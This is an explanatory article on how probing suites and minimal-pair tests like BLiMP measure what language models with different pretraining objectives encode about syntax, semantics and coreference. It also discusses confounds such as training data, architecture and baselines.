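# Probing suites and what pretraining objectives teach language models about language

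## What is a probing suite, and what does it compare?

A probing suite is a set of small prediction tasks that researchers run on a language model's internal states to find out what those states encode about language. One task might be to name a word's part of speech, and another to tell whether two phrases refer to the same person (coreference). Developers first train these models, which are neural networks, on a large body of text with a simple prediction task, such as guessing the next word. This stage is called pretraining, and the prediction task is the pretraining objective.

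Most pretraining objectives are defined without reference to nouns, clauses or pronouns, but networks still learn a good deal about them. How much they learn seems to depend on the objective. To test this, researchers run the same probing suite on networks trained with different objectives and compare the scores. They can attribute a difference in scores to the objective only if the networks are otherwise alike, and usually they are not.

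### One sentence under seven objectives

*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) illustrates grammatical labels with the sentence "Soon she was running the office". The same sentence also shows how the main pretraining objectives differ.

| Objective | Input | Required output |
|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | Soon she was running the | office |
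| Bidirectional language model (BiLM) | "Soon she was" for one network, "the office" for a second | running, from each network separately |
| Masked-word prediction | Soon she was ___ the office | running |
| Translation | the whole sentence | Bald leitete sie das Büro |
| Skip-thought | the whole sentence | a neighbouring sentence, say "She lasted a month" |
| Autoencoding | the whole sentence | the same sentence again |
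| CCG supertagging | the whole sentence | a grammatical category for each word |

In next-word prediction, or causal language modelling, the network outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, describes the cycle: the training procedure compares the prediction with the word that actually follows, then adjusts the network's parameters so that the error would shrink if the same context came up again. For a sentence of words $t_1, \dots, t_N$ the model computes

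$$p(t_1,\dots,t_N)=\prod_{k=1}^{N}p(t_k\mid t_1,\dots,t_{k-1}).$$

The network represents each word using only that word and the ones before it. At "running", it has no information about "the office", so its state can't show whether the verb has an object.

A BiLM addresses this with a second network that reads the sentence backwards and predicts each word from the words after it. Researchers then join the two networks' vectors. Zhang and Bowman trained the two directions separately. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) introduced ELMo, a well-known BiLM trained to maximise the summed log probabilities of both directions. Its two directions shared word vectors but had separate main networks. These were LSTMs, which process a sentence one word at a time and carry a state from each word to the next.

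In masked-word prediction, or masked language modelling, a model guesses a hidden word from the context on both sides. The standard example is BERT. According to *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), its developers sampled positions at random and trained the network to fill them. They also trained it to judge whether one sentence follows another, so even BERT was not trained on masked-word prediction alone.

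Translation, skip-thought and autoencoding all use an encoder and a decoder. The encoder is a network that processes the input, and it can use the context on both sides of each word. The decoder then produces the output, using only earlier words and what the encoder passes on. Researchers usually keep the encoder for probing and discard the decoder. Autoencoding differs from the other two tasks because copying requires no grammar. Zhang and Bowman's autoencoders reached a perplexity of about 1.0, the best possible score, which means that roughly one candidate word remained at each step.

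CCG supertagging needs human labels. In combinatory categorial grammar (CCG), each word's category specifies how the word combines with its neighbours. For example, "the" has the category NP/N because it takes a noun on its right and yields a noun phrase. "Running" has (S\NP)/NP here because it takes a noun phrase on its right ("the office") and then one on its left ("she") to make a sentence. Without an object, its category would be S\NP. The standard corpus has 1,327 such categories but only about 50,000 sentences. Researchers use supertagging both as a pretraining objective and as a probing task.

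### From a sentence to a score

The network turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. At layer 0 the vector depends only on the word, so "running" has the same vector in "running the office" and "running a temperature". From layer 1 upwards it also depends on the context. The vector for a word, span or sentence at a given layer is called its representation. ELMo has two LSTM layers above the word vectors, so it produces three representations of each word.

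Probing results depend on which layer is probed. In *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017) probed two-layer translation encoders for parts of speech. The first layer gave better results than the second on all five language pairs, although adding the second layer improved the translations. Comparing only top layers would underestimate what these networks encode, so many studies probe every layer and report the best result.

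Zhang and Bowman's part-of-speech task shows the whole procedure. After pretraining, they freeze the network's parameters. They feed it sentences from the Penn Treebank, a body of *Wall Street Journal* text in which annotators gave every word one of 45 tags, and store the vector that a given layer computes for each word. The vector for "running", for example, is a list of 1,000 numbers, which they pair with the tag for an *-ing* verb. They train a small classifier, the probe, on many such pairs. The probe receives only the vector, not the word or the sentence. Finally, they test the probe on held-out sentences and count the correct tags. Using vectors from the second layer of a BiLM pretrained on 5 million sentences, the probe tagged 96.6 percent of words correctly, compared with 89.9 percent for a rule that assigns each word its most common tag.

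Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, puts this in symbols. A network $f$ turns an input $x$ into a representation $f_l(x)$ at layer $l$, and a probe $g$ maps $f_l(x)$ to a label $z$. The score is then

$$\mathrm{PERF}(g, f, \mathcal{D}_O, \mathcal{D}_P),$$

where $\mathcal{D}_O$ is the data that trained the network and $\mathcal{D}_P$ the labelled data that trained and tested the probe. The objective has no place of its own among the four arguments. It enters through $f$ and $\mathcal{D}_O$, mixed up with the architecture and the text. (How much of the score belongs to $g$ instead of $f$ is a dispute in itself.)

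### From single probes to suites

Belinkov dates the first probes to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on context-free word vectors. In 2016, Shi, Padhi and Knight applied the method to a translation network. Unlike older translation systems, the network had no built-in grammar, so they asked how much syntax it had learned by itself.

Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, tested vectors for whole sentences in three ways: how long the sentence is, whether it contains a given word, and which of two words comes first. Any one of these tests would have misled on its own. Averaging word vectors discards word order, yet a probe recovered the order of two words from the average 70 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent, probably because some words tend to precede others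 in English. As the researchers enlarged their autoencoder, it kept getting better at copying sentences, but the probe's accuracy on word content peaked at 750 dimensions and then fell. Adi and colleagues acknowledged that none of their tests measured syntax or meaning, and left a fuller set to later work.

Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of the pretraining objective. They trained networks to translate the same Arabic sentences into English, German or Hebrew, and probed the Arabic side for parts of speech and word structure. English gave the best representations and Hebrew the worst, which is surprising, since Hebrew morphology resembles Arabic and English has little morphology. One explanation was that translation into English is easier, so the English network performed its task better. To check, they trained an autoencoder on the same Arabic text. It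 reproduced its input extremely well, but its representations were worse. So success at the pretraining task does not by itself produce good representations. The probes covered only parts of speech and word structure, though, so the results don't show what training on translation does for, say, coreference.

In *What you can cram into a single vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) assembled ten "probing tasks", each with 100,000 training sentences, and applied them to encoders trained with several objectives. Four of the tasks are enough to show why a suite is necessary. The figures are percentages correct, all for the same encoder design. "Top phrases" means identifying the sequence of phrases at the top of the sentence's parse tree, and "clause order" means telling whether the two halves of a sentence are in their original order.

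| Objective | Length | Word content | Top phrases | Clause order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into French | 80.1 | 58.3 | 81.9 | 75.4 |
| Autoencoding | 99.1 | 17.5 | 74.9 | 71.7 |
| Skip-thought | 66.0 | 35.7 | 72.5 | 71.0 |
| Natural language inference | 71.7 | 87.3 | 70.5 | 66.8 |

Natural language inference, a supervised objective, is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. It ranks first of the four objectives on word content and last on both top phrases and clause order. Autoencoding leads by a wide margin on the length task, so a researcher who used only that task would have judged it the best objective.

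A year later, in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) assembled seventeen tasks on single words and pairs of words, including supertagging, named entities and coreference. Their results give another reason to distrust a single task. When they pretrained networks on supervised objectives, the best objective for a given probing task was often a closely related one, so the choice of task can nearly determine which objective scores best. Zhang and Bowman raise a milder version of this concern about their own study, because language models are trained to make a prediction at every word and tagging also needs one label per word.

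### The difference that matters

What these studies are after can be written as a subtraction. Let $s_k(A)$ be the score of model $A$ on task $k$. Then the quantity sought is

$$\Delta_k = s_k(A) - s_k(B),$$

where $A$ and $B$ differ only in their objective. A suite of ten tasks gives ten such differences, and they need not agree in sign. In the table above, translation minus autoencoding comes to −19.0 for length, +40.8 for word content, +7.0 for top phrases and +3.7 for clause order. An average over these would depend mainly on which tasks the designers happened to include.

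That pair of rows is a fairly good comparison, because both models were trained on English sentences from the same parliamentary corpus. The skip-thought row is not comparable, because Conneau and colleagues trained that model on 30 million sentences from novels, against about 2 million for translation, and drew the probing sentences from the same collection of novels. If the models differ in text as well as objective, $\Delta_k$ contains both effects, and they can't be separated using the two scores alone.

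A controlled comparison therefore has to use the same text, amount of text, architecture, training computation, and probe for every objective. The text is hard to keep the same because translation needs sentence pairs and the other objectives do not. Zhang and Bowman trained models for all their objectives on one English–German corpus of 5 million sentence pairs, using only the English side where they needed no German.

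The amount of pretraining text can affect scores more than the choice of objective. Liu and colleagues pretrained a BiLM on the Penn Treebank, and its first layer averaged 65.9 across their target tasks. The same architecture and objective reached 79.1 after pretraining on 800 million words of newswire. On the Treebank text, the first-layer averages for the BiLM and the best supervised objective differed by 1.5 points.

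Architecture can matter as much. Conneau and colleagues compared two ways of condensing an LSTM's word vectors into one sentence vector, keeping the last vector or taking the maximum in each dimension. On a task of spotting sentences with one implausible word, the French translation encoder scored 52.0 with the first method and 73.2 with the second. An untrained network scored 73.3 with the second method, so the training objective had apparently contributed nothing. It also isn't always possible to use exactly the same architecture for different objectives. A next-word model must not have access to the words on its right, because they include the answer, whereas a masked-word model needs them.

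"Equal computation" can mean different things. Zhang and Bowman used the same stopping rule for all their networks, based on when performance on held-out text stopped improving. This is reasonable, but it does not give each network the same number of updates. The objectives also differ in how many predictions they make in one pass over a text, since next-word prediction makes one for every word and masked-word prediction makes them only for the hidden words.

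The probe should have the same design, labelled data and rule for picking a layer for every model compared. The labels should also come from a source independent of the training objective. One of Conneau and colleagues' encoders was trained to reproduce the parse trees of the same automatic parser that labelled several probing tasks. It learned the parser's mistakes and so scored 89.6 on the top phrases task, above the estimated human ceiling of 84.0.

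Comparisons of publicly released models usually fail on several of these counts at once. The three families that Liu and colleagues probed are typical. The original ELMo is a bidirectional LSTM language model trained on 800 million words of newswire in shuffled sentences. OpenAI's 2018 model is a transformer, a network that relates words directly to one another instead of carrying a state from word to word. It was trained to predict the next word in a similar amount of continuous, lowercased prose from unpublished books. BERT is a transformer trained to predict masked words in about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. On supertagging, the best layers scored 93.3 for ELMo, 82.7 for the OpenAI model and 93.7 for the smaller BERT.

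Liu and colleagues take the OpenAI model's deficit as a sign that context from both sides is crucial. They may well be right, since a transformer version of ELMo trained on the same newswire as the original scored 92.7, so the transformer design is probably not the cause. But the OpenAI model was also trained on books and lowercased text, either of which could also explain the deficit, and Liu and colleagues themselves attribute some of its trouble with names to the lowercasing. They left a systematic comparison of released models to others. For their own controlled test, they trained one architecture from scratch on each of twelve objectives. They used the Penn Treebank because every sentence already had the labels that the supervised objectives required, but it is tiny by the standards of pretraining.

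## How are grammar, meaning and coreference turned into scores?

To compare objectives on a question such as whether the network represents the subject of a verb, researchers first have to turn the question into a prediction task with right and wrong answers. Some tasks label whole sentences, single words, pairs of words or longer stretches of text, while others compare two sentences. The format matters because the same model can score well in one and badly in another.

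### Whole sentences

Conneau and colleagues train a probe to classify sentences, using a single vector for each sentence. The table lists all ten of their tasks. Its last two columns show the percentage correct for a probe that receives only the average of the sentence's context-free word vectors, and an estimated human or annotation ceiling.

| Task | What the probe must predict | Classes | Averaged word vectors | Ceiling |
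|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | the sentence's length band | 6 | 66.6 | 100 |
| Word content | which of 1,000 words it contains | 1,000 | 91.6 | 100 |
| Tree depth | the number of levels in its parse tree | 8 | 37.1 | 84.0 |
| Top phrases | the phrases at the top of the tree | 20 | 68.1 | 84.0 |
| Word order | intact, or with two neighbours swapped ("What you are doing out there?") | 2 | 50.8 | 98.0 |
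| Tense | past or present main verb | 2 | 89.1 | 85.0 |
| Subject number | singular or plural subject | 2 | 82.1 | 88.0 |
| Object number | singular or plural object | 2 | 79.8 | 86.5 |
| Odd word | intact, or with one noun or verb replaced | 2 | 54.2 | 81.2 |
| Clause order | intact, or with its two clauses reversed | 2 | 54.8 | 85.0 |

Conneau and colleagues class the first two tasks as surface properties, the next three as syntax and the last five as meaning. They count tense and number as meaning, although both look like grammar, because a network that treats each word as a single unit can't identify the tense from the word's ending. They concede that the boundary is "somewhat arbitrary".

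They put much of their effort into blocking shortcuts. In the tense task, no target verb appears in both the training and the test sentences. For the odd-word task, they chose replacements that form word pairs with their neighbours about as common as those the original word formed. For example, "spoonful" replaces "ploy" in "I wanted to know if it was real or a spoonful", and no rare word pair reveals the change.

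The tense task still has a shortcut. Averaged word vectors can't show which verb is the main one, yet the probe scored 89.1. In 95.2 percent of the test sentences, the main verb shares its tense with most of the other verbs, so the probe can predict the majority tense. The score is even above the ceiling, which is the share of the automatic parser's labels that one of the researchers judged correct in a sample of 200 sentences, and so isn't a strict limit.

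*Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) still uses these tasks, applying linear probes to the vector that a language model computes for the last token of the sentence. The drawback of using a single vector per sentence is that recovering the tense, for example, doesn't show which word the information came from.

### Words and pairs of words

The tasks of Liu and colleagues are more local. In most, the probe receives the vector for one word and predicts a label for it. Some labels describe the word's place in the parse tree. For "office" in "Soon she was running the office", three separate tasks test for the noun phrase that contains it, the verb phrase around that, and the larger verb phrase around both. Other labels concern meaning. In one task, the probe distinguishes the "for" in "for 2 nights", which marks a duration, from prepositions that mark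 a place or a goal. In another, it predicts, on a scale from −3 to 3, whether an event happened. "Jo didn't remember to leave" implies that Jo did not leave, while "Jo didn't remember leaving" implies that Jo probably did.

Context helps much more with some of these labels than with others. On Penn Treebank parts of speech, the probe scored 90.5 with GloVe, a widely used set of context-free word vectors, and 97.3 with the best layer of ELMo. On detecting words that make a sentence ungrammatical, it scored 14.9 with GloVe and 46.5 with the larger BERT. The wider gap on the second task is unsurprising, since a correctly spelled word is usually wrong only because of the words around it.

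For links between words, the probe receives the two words' vectors and their element-by-element product. Because the probe is linear, without the product it could only add up evidence about each word separately, and a link often depends on the combination of the two. Liu and colleagues use two versions of the task. In arc prediction, the probe decides whether a link exists, for example whether "running" is the grammatical head of "she". In arc classification, the probe receives a linked pair and names the link, in this case "subject".

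Liu and colleagues create negative examples for arc prediction by keeping the dependent word and replacing its head with a random word from the same sentence. Many of these negatives are easy to reject. For example, "soon" is an implausible head for "the" in any sentence, so the probe can reject that pair without information about the particular sentence. A high score on arc prediction therefore doesn't show that the probe can recover a full parse tree.

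### Edge probing

Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What Do You Learn from Context?*, put words, phrases and pairs into a single format, which they call edge probing. A span is a run of neighbouring words, and an edge is a set of labels on one span or on two. For a sentence $T=[t_0,\dots,t_n]$ an edge is

$$\{s^{(1)}, s^{(2)}, L\},$$

where $s^{(1)}$ and $s^{(2)}$ are the spans, $L$ contains zero or more labels, and single-span tasks omit $s^{(2)}$. The table casts all eight of their core tasks in this form. The first seven rows use the invented sentence "Soon Mary was running the Paris office, and she loved it". The last uses one of their own examples, "The burst has been caused by water hammer pressure".

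| Task | First span | Second span | Correct label | Possible labels | Training items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | running | none | *-ing* verb | 48 | 2.1 million |
| Constituents | the Paris office | none | noun phrase | 30 | 1.9 million |
| Dependencies | Mary | running | subject | 49 | 204,000 |
| Entities | Paris | none | place | 18 | 128,000 |
| Semantic roles | running | Mary | the doer | 66 | 599,000 |
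| Proto-roles (SPR1, SPR2) | running | Mary | aware, and other properties | 18 and 20 | 7,600 and 4,900 |
| Coreference | Mary | she | yes | 2 | 248,000 |
| Relations | burst | pressure | effect and cause | 19 | 6,900 |

For semantic proto-roles, annotators mark a list of properties for each participant in an event, for example whether the participant is aware of the event or changes state in it. Ordinary role labelling gives each participant one role, such as the doer. Tenney and colleagues use two proto-role datasets and add a second coreference dataset of pronoun puzzles, so the eight tasks yield ten scores.

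The probe works in three steps. First it maps each word's vector $e_i$ to 256 dimensions, with separate weights for the first and the second span ($k=1,2$):

$$e_i^{(k)} = A^{(k)}e_i + b^{(k)}.$$

Next it condenses each span into one vector by a weighted sum over the words inside it:

$$r^{(k)} = \sum_{i\in s^{(k)}} a_i^{(k)}\, e_i^{(k)}.$$

The weights $a_i^{(k)}$ add up to 1, and the probe learns them, so it can give "office" more weight than "the". Vectors for words outside the span contribute nothing. If the probe labels "Mary" as the doer, information about the rest of the sentence must already be in the vectors for "running" and "Mary". This shows where the information is located, which is uncertain with sentence vectors.

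Finally, a classifier with two layers combines the span vectors into $h$ and computes a separate probability for every label $\ell$:

$$P(\text{label}_\ell = 1) = \sigma(Wh+b)_\ell.$$

The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Separate probabilities let one edge have several labels, as proto-roles require. They also reduce every task to yes-or-no decisions, so that one measure, binary F1, serves for all of them. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of the probe's "yes" answers that are right, with recall $R$, the share of the true labels that it finds:

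$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Suppose the annotators marked Mary as aware, sentient and acting on purpose, and the probe predicts aware, sentient and changed in state. Two of its three predictions are correct, and they include two of the three true labels, so $P$, $R$ and $F_1$ are all 67 percent.

In edge probing, researchers give the probe the correct spans, so it only has to label them. Its scores are therefore higher than those of a parser that has to both find and label the spans, and the two sets of scores aren't comparable.

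### The 2019 comparison

Tenney and colleagues probed four families of models, all from 2017 and 2018. CoVe is the encoder of an English–German translation system trained on about 7 million sentences. The other three are ELMo, BERT, and OpenAI's GPT, a 2018 transformer trained to predict the next word. Newer models have replaced all four, but the suite remains in use and the comparison still illustrates well how such scores behave. The table gives F1 for the tasks other than coreference, but the averages cover all ten scores, including coreference.

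| Task | CoVe | ELMo | GPT | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 94.0 | 96.7 | 95.0 | 96.7 | 96.9 |
| Constituents | 81.6 | 84.6 | 84.6 | 86.7 | 87.0 |
| Dependencies | 83.6 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 95.1 | 95.4 |
| Entities | 90.3 | 95.6 | 92.5 | 96.2 | 96.5 |
| Semantic roles | 80.4 | 90.1 | 89.7 | 91.3 | 92.3 |
| SPR1 | 77.1 | 84.8 | 83.1 | 86.1 | 85.8 |
| SPR2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 83.5 | 83.8 | 84.1 |
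| Relations | 60.6 | 77.8 | 81.0 | 82.0 | 82.4 |
| **Average** | 78.1 | 84.4 | 84.4 | 86.3 | 87.3 |
| **Lexical baseline, average** | 69.1 | 75.4 | 73.0 | 75.1 | 75.2 |

The lexical baseline is the same probe's score when it receives the model's word vectors before any context has entered them. ELMo's average is 6.3 points above CoVe's, but its lexical baseline is also 6.3 points higher, and context adds about 9 points in each model. In absolute terms, the whole difference between the averages is present before either network processes any context, so it doesn't by itself show that language modelling teaches more than translation. ELMo builds its word vectors from characters, which probably helps with word endings, while CoVe uses GloVe.

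The ranking also depends on how the probe combines the layers. The GPT and BERT scores in the table use a weighted mixture of all layers, with weights learned for each task. Tenney and colleagues also tried joining only the top layer to the context-free vectors. This lowered GPT's average to 83.2 and BERT-large's to 84.2, which is below BERT-base's 84.8 and no better than ELMo's. The first version of their paper used only this method and concluded that ELMo was better than GPT overall. They withdrew that conclusion once GPT matched ELMo with the mixture.

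The tie is still odd, because GPT scored more than ten points below ELMo on supertagging in Liu and colleagues' results. The format may explain much of this. GPT's vectors carry no information about later words, which hurts most when the probe gets only one word's vector. With two spans, the later span's vectors can already carry information about the earlier span and the words between them. GPT does trail ELMo on parts of speech and entities, which have one short span each, and matches or beats it on dependencies and relations. But GPT also trails on SPR1, which doesn't fit this pattern, and Liu and colleagues used a simpler probe.

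Training on books may also have lowered GPT's scores, since most of the suite comes from news and the web. To test this, Tenney and colleagues trained a clone of GPT on the newswire corpus that ELMo had used. The clone's average was only 0.15 points higher than GPT's and still nearly a point below ELMo's. That gap seems to come from the top-layer method, given the tie with mixed layers. So genre probably had little effect on these tasks, though comparing one pair of models isn't enough to show how much the training text matters in general.

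Two further baselines show how much of ELMo's gain came from pretraining. In the first, Tenney and colleagues kept ELMo's context-free vectors but replaced all the weights above them with random matrices. This network still did better than the lexical baseline, because even random weights mix each word's vector with those of its neighbours, and a probe can learn to use the mixture. The learned weights accounted for over 70 percent of ELMo's average gain of about 9 points, so the architecture accounted for up to 2.7 points.

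The second baseline, a narrow window, adds to the probe a small trainable layer that combines each word's context-free vector with those of its nearest neighbours. Using one neighbour on each side closed 72 percent of the gap between the lexical baseline and full ELMo, and using two on each side closed 79 percent. The wider window matched ELMo on constituents, and Tenney and colleagues infer that most of what ELMo encodes about constituents is local. They may be right, but the experiment shows only that local information is enough for the task. The window layer learned from the probing labels and ELMo's weights did not, so the two may have reached the same score in different ways. The dependency task provides better evidence that ELMo encodes long-range information. ELMo's score dropped by only 7 points between adjacent words and words eight tokens further apart, while the window baselines'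 scores fell rapidly.

### Gain or error reduction?

From these results Tenney and colleagues conclude that context improves representations mainly for syntax, and less for meaning. To test this, one has to decide how to measure improvement. If $B$ is the lexical baseline and $F$ the full model's score, there are two obvious measures:

$$\text{absolute gain}=F-B,\qquad \text{relative error reduction}=\frac{F-B}{100-B}.$$

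For ELMo, constituents rise from 69.1 to 84.6. The gain is 15.5 points, and since 30.9 points were missing before, context removes 15.5/30.9, or 50 percent, of the error. Parts of speech rise from 90.4 to 96.7, a gain of only 6.3 points. But just 9.6 points were missing, so context removes 66 percent of the error. SPR2 rises from 82.1 to 83.1, which is 1.0 point out of 17.9, or 6 percent. Constituents come first by absolute gain and parts of speech by error reduction. The rest of ELMo's column, apart from coreference, looks like this:

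| Task | Lexical | Full | Absolute gain | Error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 80.4 | 93.9 | 13.5 | 69% |
| Part of speech | 90.4 | 96.7 | 6.3 | 66% |
| Semantic roles | 74.1 | 90.1 | 16.0 | 62% |
| Constituents | 69.1 | 84.6 | 15.5 | 50% |
| Relations | 55.7 | 77.8 | 22.1 | 50% |
| Entities | 92.0 | 95.6 | 3.6 | 45% |
| SPR1 | 80.1 | 84.8 | 4.7 | 24% |
| SPR2 | 82.1 | 83.1 | 1.0 | 6% |

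*Do We Really Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?* (2025), which still uses this suite, counts parts of speech, constituents and dependencies as syntax and the other tasks as semantics. On that split, the average absolute gain is 11.8 points for syntax and 9.5 for the five semantic tasks in the table. This difference is very small given so few tasks, and the largest gain is on relations, a semantic task. The average error reductions are 62 percent for syntax and 37 percent for semantics. These support the claim much more strongly, so it is a little surprising that Tenney and colleagues rely mostly on absolute gains.

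Two of the semantic tasks, classifying relations and labeling semantic roles, can be solved partly from keywords or grammatical position. The word "caused" anywhere in a sentence, for example, is a strong hint that the relation is cause and effect. When Tenney and colleagues gave the context-free probe a plain list of the words in the sentence, it captured more than 70 percent of ELMo's gain on relations. Semantic roles are largely core roles such as doer and undergoer, which are closely tied to subject and object. Context removed 72 percent of ELMo's error on core roles but only 35 percent on the others, such as purpose and cause. The gains are small on semantic tasks that offer neither kind of cue, which supports the claim.

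The evidence at the bottom of the table is weak, however. SPR2 has only 582 test items, and its scores have a confidence interval of about ±1 point, as large as ELMo's gain. It is safer to say that the experiment found no clear improvement on SPR2 than to say that context adds 6 percent.

Error reduction also assumes that a score of 100 is attainable, and with noisy labels it isn't. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, replaces the 100 with an estimated ceiling, the best prediction that the full input allows, and divides by the distance from floor to ceiling:

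$$\frac{\text{score}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}.$$

Garg tried this on transformers trained for a statistical task whose floor and ceiling can be calculated exactly. When the type of data changed, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, which on its own would suggest a worse representation. But the ceiling also fell, and the probe's share of the range between floor and ceiling rose from 78 to 82 percent.

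Tenney and colleagues give no ceilings, but each task's ceiling must be at least as high as the best score of any model, sampling error aside. For SPR2 that score is BERT-large's 84.1. If it were the true ceiling, ELMo would have covered 1.0 of 2.0 available points, or 50 percent. For constituents, ELMo would have covered 50 percent if the ceiling were 100, and 87 percent if it were BERT-large's 87.0. The two tasks would therefore tie at 50 percent if the constituent labels were clean and the proto-role labels very noisy. Such a large difference in noise is unlikely, but the size of syntax's advantage is uncertain until someone measures the noise.

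The baseline has problems too, because a classifier can label some test items by memorising the training data. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) puts the share of such items at 98 percent for OntoNotes parts of speech, 45 percent for constituents and 7 percent for SPR2. The first figure must be too high, since ELMo's context-free vectors score only 90.4 on that task. Still, some tasks clearly depend much less on context than others, because the same words recur with the same labels.

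Subtracting the baseline can also hide what context contributes. A deep layer may have lost information about which word it represents while gaining information about the word's role, and the two changes can cancel out in the score. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) therefore measure what a layer adds when the probe already has the context-free vector. They found that part-of-speech information is accessible in deeper layers than earlier methods had suggested. Edge probing partly avoids the problem because its mixed and joined representations always include the context-free layer. For the same reason, a full model that scores below its lexical baseline indicates noise or an imperfectly trained probe, not lost information.

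### The choice of formalism

Semantic roles and proto-roles both describe the relation between a verb and one of its participants. Yet by the same measure, context removes 62 percent of ELMo's error on semantic roles and almost none on SPR2, a proto-role dataset. Some of the difference comes from dataset size and noise, but a result about "semantics" may also partly reflect the annotation scheme used.

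Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020), in *A Matter of Framing*, tested this with multilingual BERT on texts annotated with three sets of role labels. PropBank numbers its roles, with Arg0 usually the doer. VerbNet has about 30 named roles, such as Agent and Beneficiary, which many verbs share. FrameNet's roles are specific to particular situations, such as the Buyer and Seller in buying. The English data contained 5 PropBank, 23 VerbNet and 189 FrameNet labels, but accuracy was similar, at 96, 94 and 92 percent. On a German corpus with less than a quarter as many labelled participants, accuracy was 71, 73 and 59 percent.

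The formalism had a clearer effect on which layers the probe used. Kuznetsov and Gurevych let the probe learn separate layer weights for the verb and the participant. For the participant, it favoured the layers that also worked best for dependency labels, whichever of the three schemes supplied the roles. For the verb, it relied on those layers too with English PropBank labels, but with VerbNet and FrameNet labels it relied on lower layers, where the word's identity is easiest to recover. This makes sense because the available roles in VerbNet and FrameNet depend on the class of verb. A researcher with only PropBank labels would have concluded that role information is found in the same layers as syntax.

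Two datasets with the same label scheme can test different things. Probing results for German PropBank resembled those for VerbNet and FrameNet more than those for English PropBank. Its creators had converted it from a FrameNet-style corpus and kept the numbered roles consistent within each type of situation, so information about verb classes could help the probe predict the roles.

Kuznetsov and Gurevych also returned to proto-roles. They had the probe predict a rating for each property instead of a yes or no, and some of the errors were fairly low. The mean squared error was 0.47 for whether a participant is sentient, compared with 1.29 for whether it exists as a physical object. They conclude that proto-roles can be extracted from BERT after all. But they report no context-free baseline for these errors, and a probe can infer a good deal about sentience from the word "Mary" alone, so their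 result doesn't contradict the finding that context adds little.

Syntactic formalisms can disagree about which word is the head of a phrase. In "in the office", Universal Dependencies (UD) chooses "office", while an alternative scheme, SUD, chooses "in". *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020) reports that probes recovered both kinds of tree from BERT and ELMo in 13 languages. UD fitted better overall, strongly so in Chinese, Hebrew, Hindi, Italian and Japanese. SUD fitted somewhat better in Basque, and neither scheme was clearly better in Finnish, Korean and Turkish.

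A formalism biases a comparison of objectives only if it favours one model over another. The overall preference for UD held for both BERT and ELMo, so subtracting one model's score from the other's should cancel most of it. Kuznetsov and Gurevych probed a single model, so their results don't show whether a different objective would do better with different role labels.

### Minimal pairs

Researchers can score a language model from the probabilities it already computes, without choosing labels or using a probe. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one feature, which makes one acceptable and the other not. The model gets the pair right if it assigns the acceptable sentence the higher probability, and random guessing would get 50 percent of pairs right.

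*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known suite of this kind. It has 67 sets of 1,000 English sentence pairs, grouped into 12 phenomena. Linguists wrote a template for each set, and a program filled it from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items, keeping the two sentences in each pair equal in length. The table shows the percentage correct on half of the phenomena for individual human judges and for GPT-2, the best model tested.

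| Phenomenon | Acceptable | Unacceptable | GPT-2 | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive agreement | Many girls insulted themselves. | Many girls insulted herself. | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| Subject–verb agreement | These casseroles disgust Kayla. | These casseroles disgusts Kayla. | 89.0 | 90.9 |
| Words that need a negative context | The truck has clearly tipped over. | The truck has ever tipped over. | 78.9 | 88.1 |
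| Argument structure | Rose wasn't disturbing Mark. | Rose wasn't boasting Mark. | 78.3 | 90.0 |
| Quantifiers | No boy knew fewer than six guys. | No boy knew at most six guys. | 71.3 | 86.6 |
| Islands (limits on moving question words) | Which bikes is John fixing? | Which is John fixing bikes? | 70.6 | 84.9 |

GPT-2 scored 81.5 overall, an LSTM trained on 83 million tokens of Wikipedia scored 69.8, and a simple model of five-word sequences scored 61.2. Individual human judges agreed with the intended answer 88.6 percent of the time, and the majority of 20 judges did so 96.4 percent of the time. Later models have closed most of the gap with humans. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 articles from July 2025 or earlier in *The Grammar of Transformers* and found that the best transformer matched or exceeded the human score in 7 of the 11 categories they compared.

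The method works only if acceptability alone accounts for the difference between the two probabilities. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) explains that a sentence's probability depends on how likely its message is as well as on its grammar, so the two sentences of a pair should express the same message. Agreement pairs nearly do, but the argument-structure pair in the table does not, because "disturbing" and "boasting" are different verbs with their own frequencies. Part of the difference between GPT-2's scores on agreement and on argument structure may therefore come from the test sentences.

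*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) adds that BLiMP's templates often produce implausible sentences with little variety in structure. Warstadt and colleagues had already addressed the implausibility. They argued that "Sam ran around some glaciers" is odd, but its unacceptable partner is just as odd, so the comparison remains fair. Their argument does not address the lack of variety.

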